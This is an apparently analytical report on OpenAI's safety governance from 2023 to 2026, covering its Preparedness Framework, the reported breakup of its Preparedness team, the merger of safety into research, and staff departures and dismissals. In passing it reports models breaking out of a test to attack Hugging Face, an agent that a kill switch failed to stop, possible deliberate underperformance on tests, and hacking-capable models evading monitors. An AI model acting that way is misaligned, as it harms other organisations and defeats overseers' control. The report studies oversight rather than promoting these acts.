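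OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) required the team to keep a scorecard rating the risk from each danger, with and without safeguards. The team also had to forecast how the risks would change, look for dangers the scorecard did not cover, and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

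OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical case. The Preparedness team discovers a better way to prompt models and now expects one still in training to pose a "critical" hacking risk within six months, so it asks for an urgent review. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards that reduce the risk. The team then repeats its tests every month, and qualified outside auditors confirm the results if OpenAI can find any.

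### From a test score to a release

OpenAI replaced these rules in April 2025. Another invented case, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, shows how the newer version works.

Before release, staff run automated tests, such as 100 simulated break-ins. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level. If the threshold were 60 and the model succeeded 68 times, staff would put the score in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects its meaning, such as faults in some of the simulated systems. OpenAI treats any such result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because attackers may later find better tools. If a model seems to do badly on purpose, the company can use a cautious estimate of its real ability.

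The Safety Advisory Group then decides on the risk level. A score of 68 isn't enough to determine the level, because the group considers all the evidence and can ask for deeper tests. A model is High for hacking if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives someone with basic training real help in making a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering of a biological threat without human help.

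If the group rates the hacking model High, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how well each safeguard has to work. To stop malicious users, OpenAI might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, or offer it only to trusted customers. OpenAI also has to consider that the model might do harm without anyone asking it to, and could limit its internet access or have another AI system check its actions. A model that can hack might get around the monitoring OpenAI relies on to control other risks, so the rules require safeguards against this even before large-scale use inside the company. Staff describe the safeguards, the evidence for them and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.

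The advisory group reads this report and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It also considers what other companies have released. If a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own requirements. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

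The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, accepts whatever risk remains, and is responsible for giving the work enough resources. The advisory group depends on other people's tests, so a shortage of testers could weaken the evidence even if no one overrules the group.

OpenAI had a stricter rule for Critical models. In 2025 it had not worked out adequate safeguards for them, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it did. It also expected to update its rules before it built a Critical model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was still rewriting them on 18 August 2026, two weeks before it rated Astra Critical. It is unclear whether OpenAI finished the new version before that rating.

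### The team disappears from the rules

The 2025 rules keep most of the 2023 decision-making process but give the Preparedness team no part in it. OpenAI assigned responsibilities to the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board's committee. It didn't specify who writes the Capabilities Report. OpenAI wrote in 2025 only that "we" could ask for an urgent review, which the Preparedness team could do under the 2023 rules.

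The board also lost its monthly report from the team. Under the 2023 rules, it was to receive the relevant documents without asking. Under the 2025 rules, the board's committee is to have "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. A regular report can contain warnings that the committee would not think to ask about, though a committee that knows what to ask for may be just as well informed.

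The 2025 rules also changed how OpenAI tests its models. Obsolete quotes Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, who was "overall happy" about the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had specially trained for dangerous tasks. The 2025 rules call for testing a version that almost never refuses requests, and mention special training only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, the files that let others run and modify it. This could affect the results, because a model that answers every question about viruses may still answer less accurately than one trained on virology.

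The 2025 rules do not mention the team, so OpenAI could disband it without breaking them, as long as someone still ran the tests and wrote the reports. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, still lists the "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes to the framework. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, about two months before the team's reported closure.

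### Three heads in less than three years

Madry ran the team for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI told employees that he would take a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning, but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent. Both descriptions may be fair. By 2025 OpenAI said advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so the move may have been good for Madry's career but bad for Preparedness. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

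His successor was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had founded Meta's Responsible AI team. Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard four years earlier, managed the daily work. Quiñonero left the post around March 2025, after roughly eight months, and joined a team working on healthcare. A spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new rules and would probably still contribute to preparedness "in some capacity".

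OpenAI then described an arrangement that sounds much like the one reported in 2026. The spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities or tests and others on safeguards. The company had also put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years and had chaired the group for two months, decided which safeguards were necessary.

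It is hard to tell how much of a separate team remained after that. One former employee wrote to Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced another head for about ten months, almost a third of the time between the team's creation and the end of July 2026. The work continued during those months. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. The process could evidently run for a while without a publicly known head, so the loss of a head does not by itself show that the tests have ended.

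In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, which suggests that the company again wanted one person in charge of it. He held the job for about five months. The Next Web reports that he has stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself.

### The dispute of August 2026

The Financial Times published its report weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI gave streamlining as the reason for the change. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

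"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat received the same statement for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The statement did not name the leaders, and The Next Web notes that OpenAI had not previously said that they reported to Jain. OpenAI had moved her department under its research group in July.

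The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that different people are responsible for different subjects, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. If Engadget's account is right, OpenAI also accepts that it reorganized the work. OpenAI did not say in its statement who replaced Scandinaro, how many people are on the team, or whether the subject leaders and their staff form one unit. As of 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

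News outlets also summarize the original report differently. ETV Bharat wrote that senior employees had moved from Preparedness into other teams to handle subjects such as hacking and biology. Engadget and The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had given these responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. If Preparedness staff kept their subjects when they moved, the people who knew the tests may still be running them, but if staff already on other teams took over, the experienced testers may be doing something else and their replacements would have to learn the work.

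In 2023, the Preparedness team proposed a risk level, the Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence, and the company's leaders decided. Under the 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Next Web overstates the team's former power when it argues that the team used to decide when a model had reached a critical threshold, and that senior people in the teams shipping the product now decide.

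### A split or a change of boss

The public evidence best fits a division of the team's duties and the departure of its head. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so it was probably not a layoff, and there is no sign that OpenAI moved the whole team to unrelated products. A transfer of the entire team to a new manager is harder to rule out, because OpenAI says the team still exists and all the subject leaders have the same boss. If they and their staff still work as one group under Jain, the company may have done little more than replace Scandinaro with her.

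However, the spokesperson's statement would be true even if the subject leaders worked in three different departments. Reporting to the same executive does not make people a team, since by that standard everyone under a chief executive would be one team. OpenAI could have rebutted the Financial Times more convincingly by naming the person who runs Preparedness. Preparedness seems to have kept its name, but it apparently no longer has a separate head, and several people are responsible for its work. "Disbanded" is a reasonable description, though "split up" is more accurate.

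The danger, as with the invented Model Risk team, is that nobody considers the results as a whole. The Safety Advisory Group partly protects OpenAI against this by reviewing the results on every subject. But it judges reports instead of running tests, so it might not notice if the testing became less thorough. Jain could warn the group, but as head of safety she has many other responsibilities.

The assessments continued after July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, and OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Some of the testing may have happened before the reorganization, so the rating is limited evidence of how well the new arrangement works. The rating does make it unlikely that OpenAI had abandoned this kind of testing.

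### Madry's return

Madry had left OpenAI in May 2026, saying he wanted to concentrate on how AI could transform the economy. In October he announced his return. According to Infobae, he said that AI had entered a different phase since he left and that safety now had to become a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to help with questions about the pace of progress, its implications, and how they should affect OpenAI's strategy. Altman thanked him for taking this on.

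Madry's new role does not make him the head of Preparedness again, and neither he nor Pachocki gave his formal title. Infobae writes that his immediate task will be to decide which safety controls the most capable models need before they reach users or outside systems, but the posts it quotes are less specific. He knows the original process better than almost anyone. Working with the chief scientist may give him more influence than he had as a team leader, but it could also leave him advising on strategy while other people run the tests.

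OpenAI also lost David Robinson, who had worked on the same process, leading the writing of its system cards. He resigned in early October and published an essay arguing that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being careful enough. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process with more checkpoints, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to the public. The company wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 rules required the group to review every release they covered. The new wording may just be loose, or the group may now see fewer cases. The August statement, which puts Jain above three unnamed leaders, still seems to be the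 clearest public account of who runs the tests.

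## The 2026 merger of safety and research at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also works in research, a change the company confirmed. Its earlier reorganizations had mostly affected one team at a time, but this one gave the whole safety organization a new boss. Within three months the head of safety had left, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, and the employee who led the writing of its system cards had resigned in protest. The merger may not be the only cause, since the best-documented complaints are about the company's pace and culture, and some of the problems are older than the merger.

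### The reporting lines before and after

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. He took over from Lilian Weng, who left to co-found the startup Thinking Machines Lab. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, his work covered model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and "rule-based reward systems", which train a model by scoring its answers against written rules. Mia (Amelia) Glaese, who held up some training runs in August, was head of alignment and a vice president of research.

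Altman oversaw the safety teams directly until the spring of 2026. He then handed them to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the security teams to Greg Brockman, the president. Altman wanted to concentrate on raising money and building data centres. This account comes from Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which is a secondhand account of a report in The Information, so it is less certain than what happened in July.

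Zeff (2026) first reported the July change in Wired, in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, after seeing a memo from Chen to the staff. The safety teams would now report to Glaese, whose role expanded to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* (aidatumpoint).

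| Period | Head of safety systems | Executives above that post |
|---|---|---|
| Until spring 2026 | Heidecke | Altman |
| Spring to July 2026 | Heidecke | Chen, then Altman |
| From July 2026 | Jain (interim) | Glaese, then Chen, then Altman |

If the account of the spring change is right, the safety teams had stopped reporting directly to the chief executive about three months before the July merger, which added another layer of management between them. Reports of Chen's memo give no sign that he changed the formal process for releasing a model. But managers decide who gets promoted, how many testers there are and how long a test may take, so the new reporting structure could affect the evidence that reaches the Safety Advisory Group.

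"Merger" may also be too strong a word. According to Zeff, the memo put the safety and research staff under a common boss. He doesn't report that OpenAI combined any individual teams or moved testers to other work, and he gives no headcount. Glaese was already responsible for alignment, so OpenAI did not put safety under someone who had worked only on making models more capable.

OpenAI kept Heidecke's role, with Jain in it and Glaese above it, although Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* suggests that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace it. The Next Web wrote in July that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. In its August statement on the Preparedness team, OpenAI called Jain the head of safety, which may or may not mean that it had given her the job permanently.

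### Heidecke's departure

Heidecke told staff in the week of 10 July that he was leaving, and aidatumpoint dates his exit to the end of the month. Zeff reports that he left after a reorganization but gives no reason. The order of events fits two explanations. Heidecke may have left because a new layer of management had been placed above him, or he may have planned to leave anyway and OpenAI may have used the vacancy to rearrange the department.

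Others left that summer too. Axios reports that Sandhini Agarwal, the former chair of the Safety Advisory Group, left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year in the job. Dylan Scandinaro gave up the Preparedness post at about the same time, and Achiam left the company the same month. Whatever their reasons, OpenAI lost several people who knew its safety process well just as Glaese and Jain took over that process.

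### Chen's reasons

Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. He said that, as a result, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

Faster releases might call for closer coordination between safety testers and researchers. Suppose a full set of safety tests takes four weeks. If the company releases a model every six months, the testers can wait until the model is finished and still take up only a small part of the cycle. If it releases one every six weeks, the same tests take up two-thirds of the cycle, so the testers would have to start on unfinished versions. Researchers would have to hand these over, explain what was still going to change, and sometimes wait for results before continuing. The two groups can disagree at each of these steps, and a shared boss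 can settle the disagreement quickly.

The weakness in this reasoning is that Chen had apparently been in charge of both groups since the spring. The merger moved the decision down a level, from Chen to Glaese, which could still save time if Chen was too busy to settle every argument about a test. But it also made Chen less likely to hear about disagreements between safety staff and researchers, because Glaese can now settle them without telling him. Before July, Heidecke could take them to Chen and argue the safety side himself.

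Chen gave a somewhat different reason in public. He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in important decisions about models, products and launches. He was promising safety staff more influence, whereas the memo described a problem with logistics. A shared boss helps with logistics almost automatically, but safety staff gain influence only if Glaese invites them into decisions early and sometimes takes their side against her own research schedule.

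In August she put some training runs on hold, which is evidence that someone in her position can slow research down. But she did so after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, when the whole company was under pressure to act. The hold is weaker evidence of what she would do in an ordinary week with a launch approaching.

Critics cited by The Next Web argue the opposite, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Neither side has much direct evidence from OpenAI yet. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't support either argument. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates it to July, when Glaese had only just taken charge, and OpenAI had probably designed the tests and controls involved before the merger. Chen's memo came before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the merger was not a response to it.

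Chen treats the faster pace as a fact that the safety staff have to adapt to. OpenAI could instead have lengthened its release cycles, and several of the employees who later criticized the company wanted something like that.

### Whether this was the second merger

The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had moved its safety organization under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. It did not say when the first time was.

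The closures of Superalignment and AGI Readiness were not mergers of safety and research, because each affected only one team. Nor was the restructuring that OpenAI described in April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the restructuring put safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a committee rather than a research department.

The best match is the transfer from Altman to Chen in the spring of 2026, which put the safety teams under the head of research. If The Next Web meant this transfer, its count is correct, but the word "again" in its headline is misleading because it suggests that OpenAI separated safety from research after first merging them. There is no sign of such a separation, and the two changes look more like consecutive steps in the same direction. The article also wrongly calls Mission Alignment the successor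 to Superalignment, so its history of OpenAI's teams needs to be read with some caution.

### Complaints about pace

The clearest complaint about pace concerns events before the merger. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed a warning to top executives months before the company's models "went rogue". The executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release its models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

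If the warning came months before July, Heidecke was still head of safety systems. The older structure evidently did not stop executives from putting a release date ahead of a security warning, so restoring it would not be enough to fix this problem. The case also gives some support to Chen's description of a release schedule that was straining the company's safety work, though not necessarily to his remedy.

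Many more employees had objected to the speed of the whole industry. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Wang, who also signed it, described it as asking the US government to pace AI development. She put the total at almost 1,400 signatures, which she estimated was 8% to 10% of everyone working at the leading AI laboratories. The petition is good evidence of widespread concern about speed, but people could sign it whether or not they supported the merger.

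### Robinson's essay

David Robinson was OpenAI's Safety Transparency Lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He had worked there for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. In his essay in The Atlantic, he mainly attacks the way the company learns.

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson calls this trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that it "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. His examples include the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

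The usual defence of iterative deployment is that a company can't foresee every problem in a laboratory, so it should find problems while they are small. Robinson argues that they don't stay small. A company can correct a chatbot's rude answer the next day, but a correction doesn't undo the damage if a group of agents breaks into another company. After a permanent loss of control, there would be no second attempt.

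Robinson wants AI companies to learn from experts in fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, which use redundancy, or several safeguards, so that one broken part or one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. In the passages quoted in the press, he does not mention the new reporting lines or use redundancy to argue against the merger. One could make that argument, since a separate head of safety is a kind of backup for a research executive who misjudges a risk. His criticism would apply just as well to the company Heidecke worked for.

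Robinson also said he thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but found it next to impossible because everything at the company was moving so fast. He was the lead writer of the system cards, which describe the company's tests, so he presumably saw much of the process he criticized. He may have seen less of the arguments that led to decisions.

### The three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak worked on the safety team and the other two on alignment. Glaese oversaw both kinds of work after July.

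OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of sensitive information, not safety advocacy, the Associated Press reports. The company did not identify the information or say what each person had done.

The researchers say their managers gave each of them a different reason. The table combines the accounts in their open letter and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
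|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' written reasoning; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Alignment tests; monitoring models' written reasoning | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) | Accessing an executive's email | She opened one by mistake and reported it within minutes |

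OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had put nothing in writing and had not told him what he had said wrong, or when. He and Balesni later said that managers had also cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that their use of it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

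Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before. On her phone, that inbox was mixed in with her own. According to Hindustan Times, the spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

The inquiry began after The Information published an article on 1 September about the design of Astra. Investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. He and the three researchers deny leaking anything confidential.

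All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI or criticized OpenAI. That is a reason to suspect retaliation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI would probably have questioned the same people even if it had no wish to silence them. A company searching for a leak to an outside safety researcher would start with employees who talk to such researchers, and those employees are likely to be among the most outspoken. The Wall Street Journal reports that the security team also called in others. If some of them used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would be much less credible.

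The dismissals may have done some damage even if OpenAI had good grounds. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who once led the economists in AGI Readiness, warned employees that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Safety researchers who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, let outside assessors work inside the company, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and continue to support open discussion.

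OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Thezvi points out that the company would have said so even if it didn't mean it, because no AI company would announce that it opposed openness. Clear written rules would be better evidence, since employees could hold managers to them.

In their letter, which does not complain about the merger, Korbak and colleagues wrote that "until last week" they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. That period includes almost three months under Glaese, so by their account the atmosphere changed with the dismissals, not with the new reporting lines.

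### Two disputes inside the merged department

Two earlier disagreements are more directly relevant to the merger. One was over the scope of METR's investigation, which the Wall Street Journal reports caused friction inside OpenAI. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. In the end METR carried out a limited inquiry, and its staff and a Redwood researcher worked in OpenAI's offices for six days.

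An executive responsible for both research and safety has reasons to take either side in such a dispute, because she has to protect the design of the models and needs investigators to find out why those models attacked another company. A separate head of safety could have argued for more access without having to protect the research. But OpenAI's other leaders would still have wanted to protect its secrets, so METR might have ended up with the same six days.

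The other disagreement was about the design of the models, and whether safety staff could still check their written reasoning. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI recently changed its design so that a model can think for longer before it produces each piece of text. This seems to make the model more capable but may leave fewer written steps for people to check.

Balesni had sent colleagues a proposal by Greenblatt asking companies to avoid such changes. He posted it in a channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak studied why the reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor, and says he raised concerns about this for months.

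This is close to an ideal test of Chen's promise, because few decisions about a model come earlier or matter more than its basic design. Senior people clearly listened to the researchers, but it is much less clear whether the researchers had any influence. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, but that falls short of a promise to give up a useful design if rivals keep it. Astra is an unfair test in one respect. OpenAI already had preliminary results from the model in August and had probably settled much of its design before Glaese took over the safety teams, so the design of its successors would be a better test.

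### Checks from outside the company

Checks from outside the chain of command matter more when the people who build the models and the people who check them share a boss. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three bodies outside that chain: the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out of its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company.

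OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalizing contracts with such assessors, according to Financial Express. About two weeks later, it said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

Anthropic, a rival developer, agreed in the same month to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees. The agreement still bars employees from sharing the architecture of Anthropic's models, which the company considers too likely to leak. If OpenAI made a similar exception, assessors could examine how a model behaves but might not be able to see the design changes that most worried Korbak and Balesni.

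## Where the staff went

Most people on the disbanded teams seem to have moved to another job at the same company, at least at first. Twitter, the clear exception, dismissed almost its whole team. Companies usually name the group that staff joined and say little else, so it is much harder to find out what they did there.

What became of a team member can be sorted into four outcomes:

- safety work in another group at the same company
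- capabilities work (making models more able) or product work at the same company
- safety work elsewhere
- other work elsewhere, or unknown

These categories are rough, since one job can combine safety and product work.

### The teams compared

The table below gives the staffing figures for each team. "Dismissed" covers only people who lost their jobs when a company cut or closed a team. It excludes everyone who resigned. It also excludes the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, because their dismissals were not part of a team's closure.

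| Team | Size | Moved | Dismissed | Receiving groups | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics (2022) | At least six | None known | All but one, according to a member | None | Exact size; what the last member did |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation (2022) | About 20, or "dozens" | Most, according to Meta | Unknown; jobs not guaranteed | Various teams | How many found a post |
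| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (2022–23) | 30 in 2020; about 7 at the end | Most | About 7 | Product teams and other groups | Size just before the first cut |
| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | Unknown | Most or all who remained | Some, earlier that year | Generative AI; AI infrastructure | How many still did safety work |
| Google, Responsible Innovation (2024) | Unknown | Unknown | None reported | Probably Trust and Safety | How many moved |
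| OpenAI, Superalignment (2024) | About 25 | Those who had not resigned | None reported at the closure | Other research teams | Which teams; who stayed in safety |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (2024) | Unknown | All who stayed | None reported | The chief economist's group; "other teams" | Where most of them went |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (2026) | 6 or 7 | All | None | Unnamed teams; a new chief futurist post | The new jobs |
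| OpenAI, safety organization (2026) | Unknown | New boss; no transfers reported | None reported | Research leadership | Whether anyone's work changed |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (2026) | Unknown | Disputed | None apparent | Existing teams | Whether the testers kept their subjects |

If Microsoft's team still had 30 people when the company reorganized it, about 23 of them moved, though the real number could be lower. Microsoft is the only company in the table that both moved and dismissed people in numbers outsiders can estimate.

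Most reports of transfers come from the companies themselves and describe staff at a single point in time. Rosie Campbell would count as a successful transfer from AGI Readiness on the day the team closed, but she left OpenAI soon afterwards. Finding out what transfers led to requires following individuals for longer.

### Twelve authors of one paper

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the easiest to follow because its researchers published under their own names. Burns and colleagues' December 2023 paper, which tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, had twelve authors. This section compares where the twelve worked at the end of August 2024, about three months after OpenAI disbanded the team, with where they worked in 2026.

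Bowen Baker is the clearest example of someone who stayed in safety research at OpenAI. He co-wrote *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on the company's alignment blog that April. It provides data and code for testing how well a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Its subject differs from that of the 2023 paper, but both concern how to supervise a model. Baker was probably at OpenAI in August 2024, though his exact work then is unconfirmed.

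Leo Gao probably also stayed, at least until late 2025. According to mishka_discord (2025), a personal blog, he commented in MIT Technology Review on new OpenAI research into making a model's internal workings easier to follow, described in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The blog does not name his employer, so this is weaker evidence than a signed paper, and it does not show where he worked in 2026.

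Jan Leike now co-leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*. The profile lists no job between OpenAI and Anthropic, so he probably moved directly. Foresight Institute's undated profile *Jan Kirchner* describes Jan Hendrik Kirchner as an Anthropic researcher working on alignment and model safety. Kirchner had left OpenAI by late August 2024, but it is unclear whether he had joined Anthropic by then.

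Pavel Izmailov is harder to classify. He wrote on an older version of his website that he had moved from Superalignment to reasoning research at OpenAI. In a conference biography, *Keynote 6*, Izmailov (2025) adds that he contributed to OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and later, at Anthropic, to the Claude 3.7 reasoning and coding model, which is mostly capabilities work. By January 2026 he was an Anthropic research scientist and a professor at New York University, according to The MAD Podcast's *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated* (2026). He lists alignment among his current interests, alongside reasoning and AI for science, so he may also do some safety work.

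His LinkedIn profile reportedly listed May 2024 as the end of his job at OpenAI. If so, he moved to capabilities work on reasoning while Superalignment still existed, and the team's closure cannot have caused the move.

Collin Burns left OpenAI by late August 2024 and joined Anthropic that December. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models, but he lost the post almost at once. Hansen, of the technology news site MeriTalk, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still being hired. The accounts differ on whether he ever held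 the job, and his work since then is unknown.

Jeff Wu had left OpenAI by late August 2024, and his next job is also unknown. Of the remaining five authors, Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. This report does not trace his later work or the careers of the other four, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar, though public records of them may well exist.

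| Outcome | End of August 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work in another group at OpenAI | 2 (Baker and Gao, both probable) | 1 (Baker) |
| Capabilities or product work at OpenAI | 0 confirmed | 0 confirmed |
| Safety work elsewhere | 1 (Leike, probable) | 2 (Leike; Kirchner, probable) |
| Other work elsewhere, or unknown | 9 (Aschenbrenner, Burns, Chen, Ecoffet, Izmailov, Joglekar, Kirchner, Sutskever, Wu) | 9 (Aschenbrenner, Burns, Chen, Ecoffet, Gao, Izmailov, Joglekar, Sutskever, Wu) |

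The zeros for capabilities and product work at OpenAI are weak evidence that nobody moved into those roles. If Chen, Ecoffet and Joglekar all moved to product groups at OpenAI, that would be the most common known outcome at both dates. People who move to product work are also harder to find because they may stop publishing, while researchers who stay in alignment keep publishing and those who join a rival often update a public profile.

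The authors are an imperfect sample of Superalignment for other reasons. They describe the paper as a project of the "Superalignment Generalization team", which was only one part of the group, so people who worked on other problems are missing. The sample includes both of Superalignment's leaders, who were more likely than junior engineers to get job offers elsewhere. It also leaves out anyone who joined after December 2023.

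The twelve may not all have belonged to the team. In their post announcing the paper on OpenAI's website, Burns and colleagues list only eight people as authors. They list Chen, Ecoffet, Joglekar and Sutskever as "contributors", along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A contributor could still be on the team, since Sutskever led Superalignment, but some of the others may have helped with the experiments while working elsewhere at OpenAI.

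### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a broader estimate in August 2024. He told Goldman of Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. Fortune's headline described the loss as "nearly half".

Goldman does not explain how Kokotajlo arrived at either number. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, so he would have known many of these people. He quit before most of the departures Goldman lists, but he still had friends doing AGI safety work there, so he may have counted from memory and asked them who had gone. The article names ten people who left, including Leike and Sutskever, four fewer than the fourteen his estimate implies. Kokotajlo himself could be one of the other four.

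Kokotajlo must have defined AGI safety staff fairly narrowly. Superalignment alone had about 25 people when OpenAI closed it. If all of them were among the 30 people he counted, he included only about five others at OpenAI, even though the company also had Preparedness and AGI Readiness teams. The estimate also excludes staff who worked on the safety of current models, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI hired replacements.

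OpenAI did not respond before publication. The next day, Goldman added a statement from a spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its safety record, considered "rigorous debate" about AI risks crucial and would continue to engage with governments and others. The spokesperson did not dispute the numbers or provide OpenAI's own. This slightly favours Kokotajlo's estimate, because OpenAI could count its staff much more easily than he could. But companies often avoid discussing staff numbers, and without an agreed definition of AGI safety work, OpenAI could have justified a wide range of figures.

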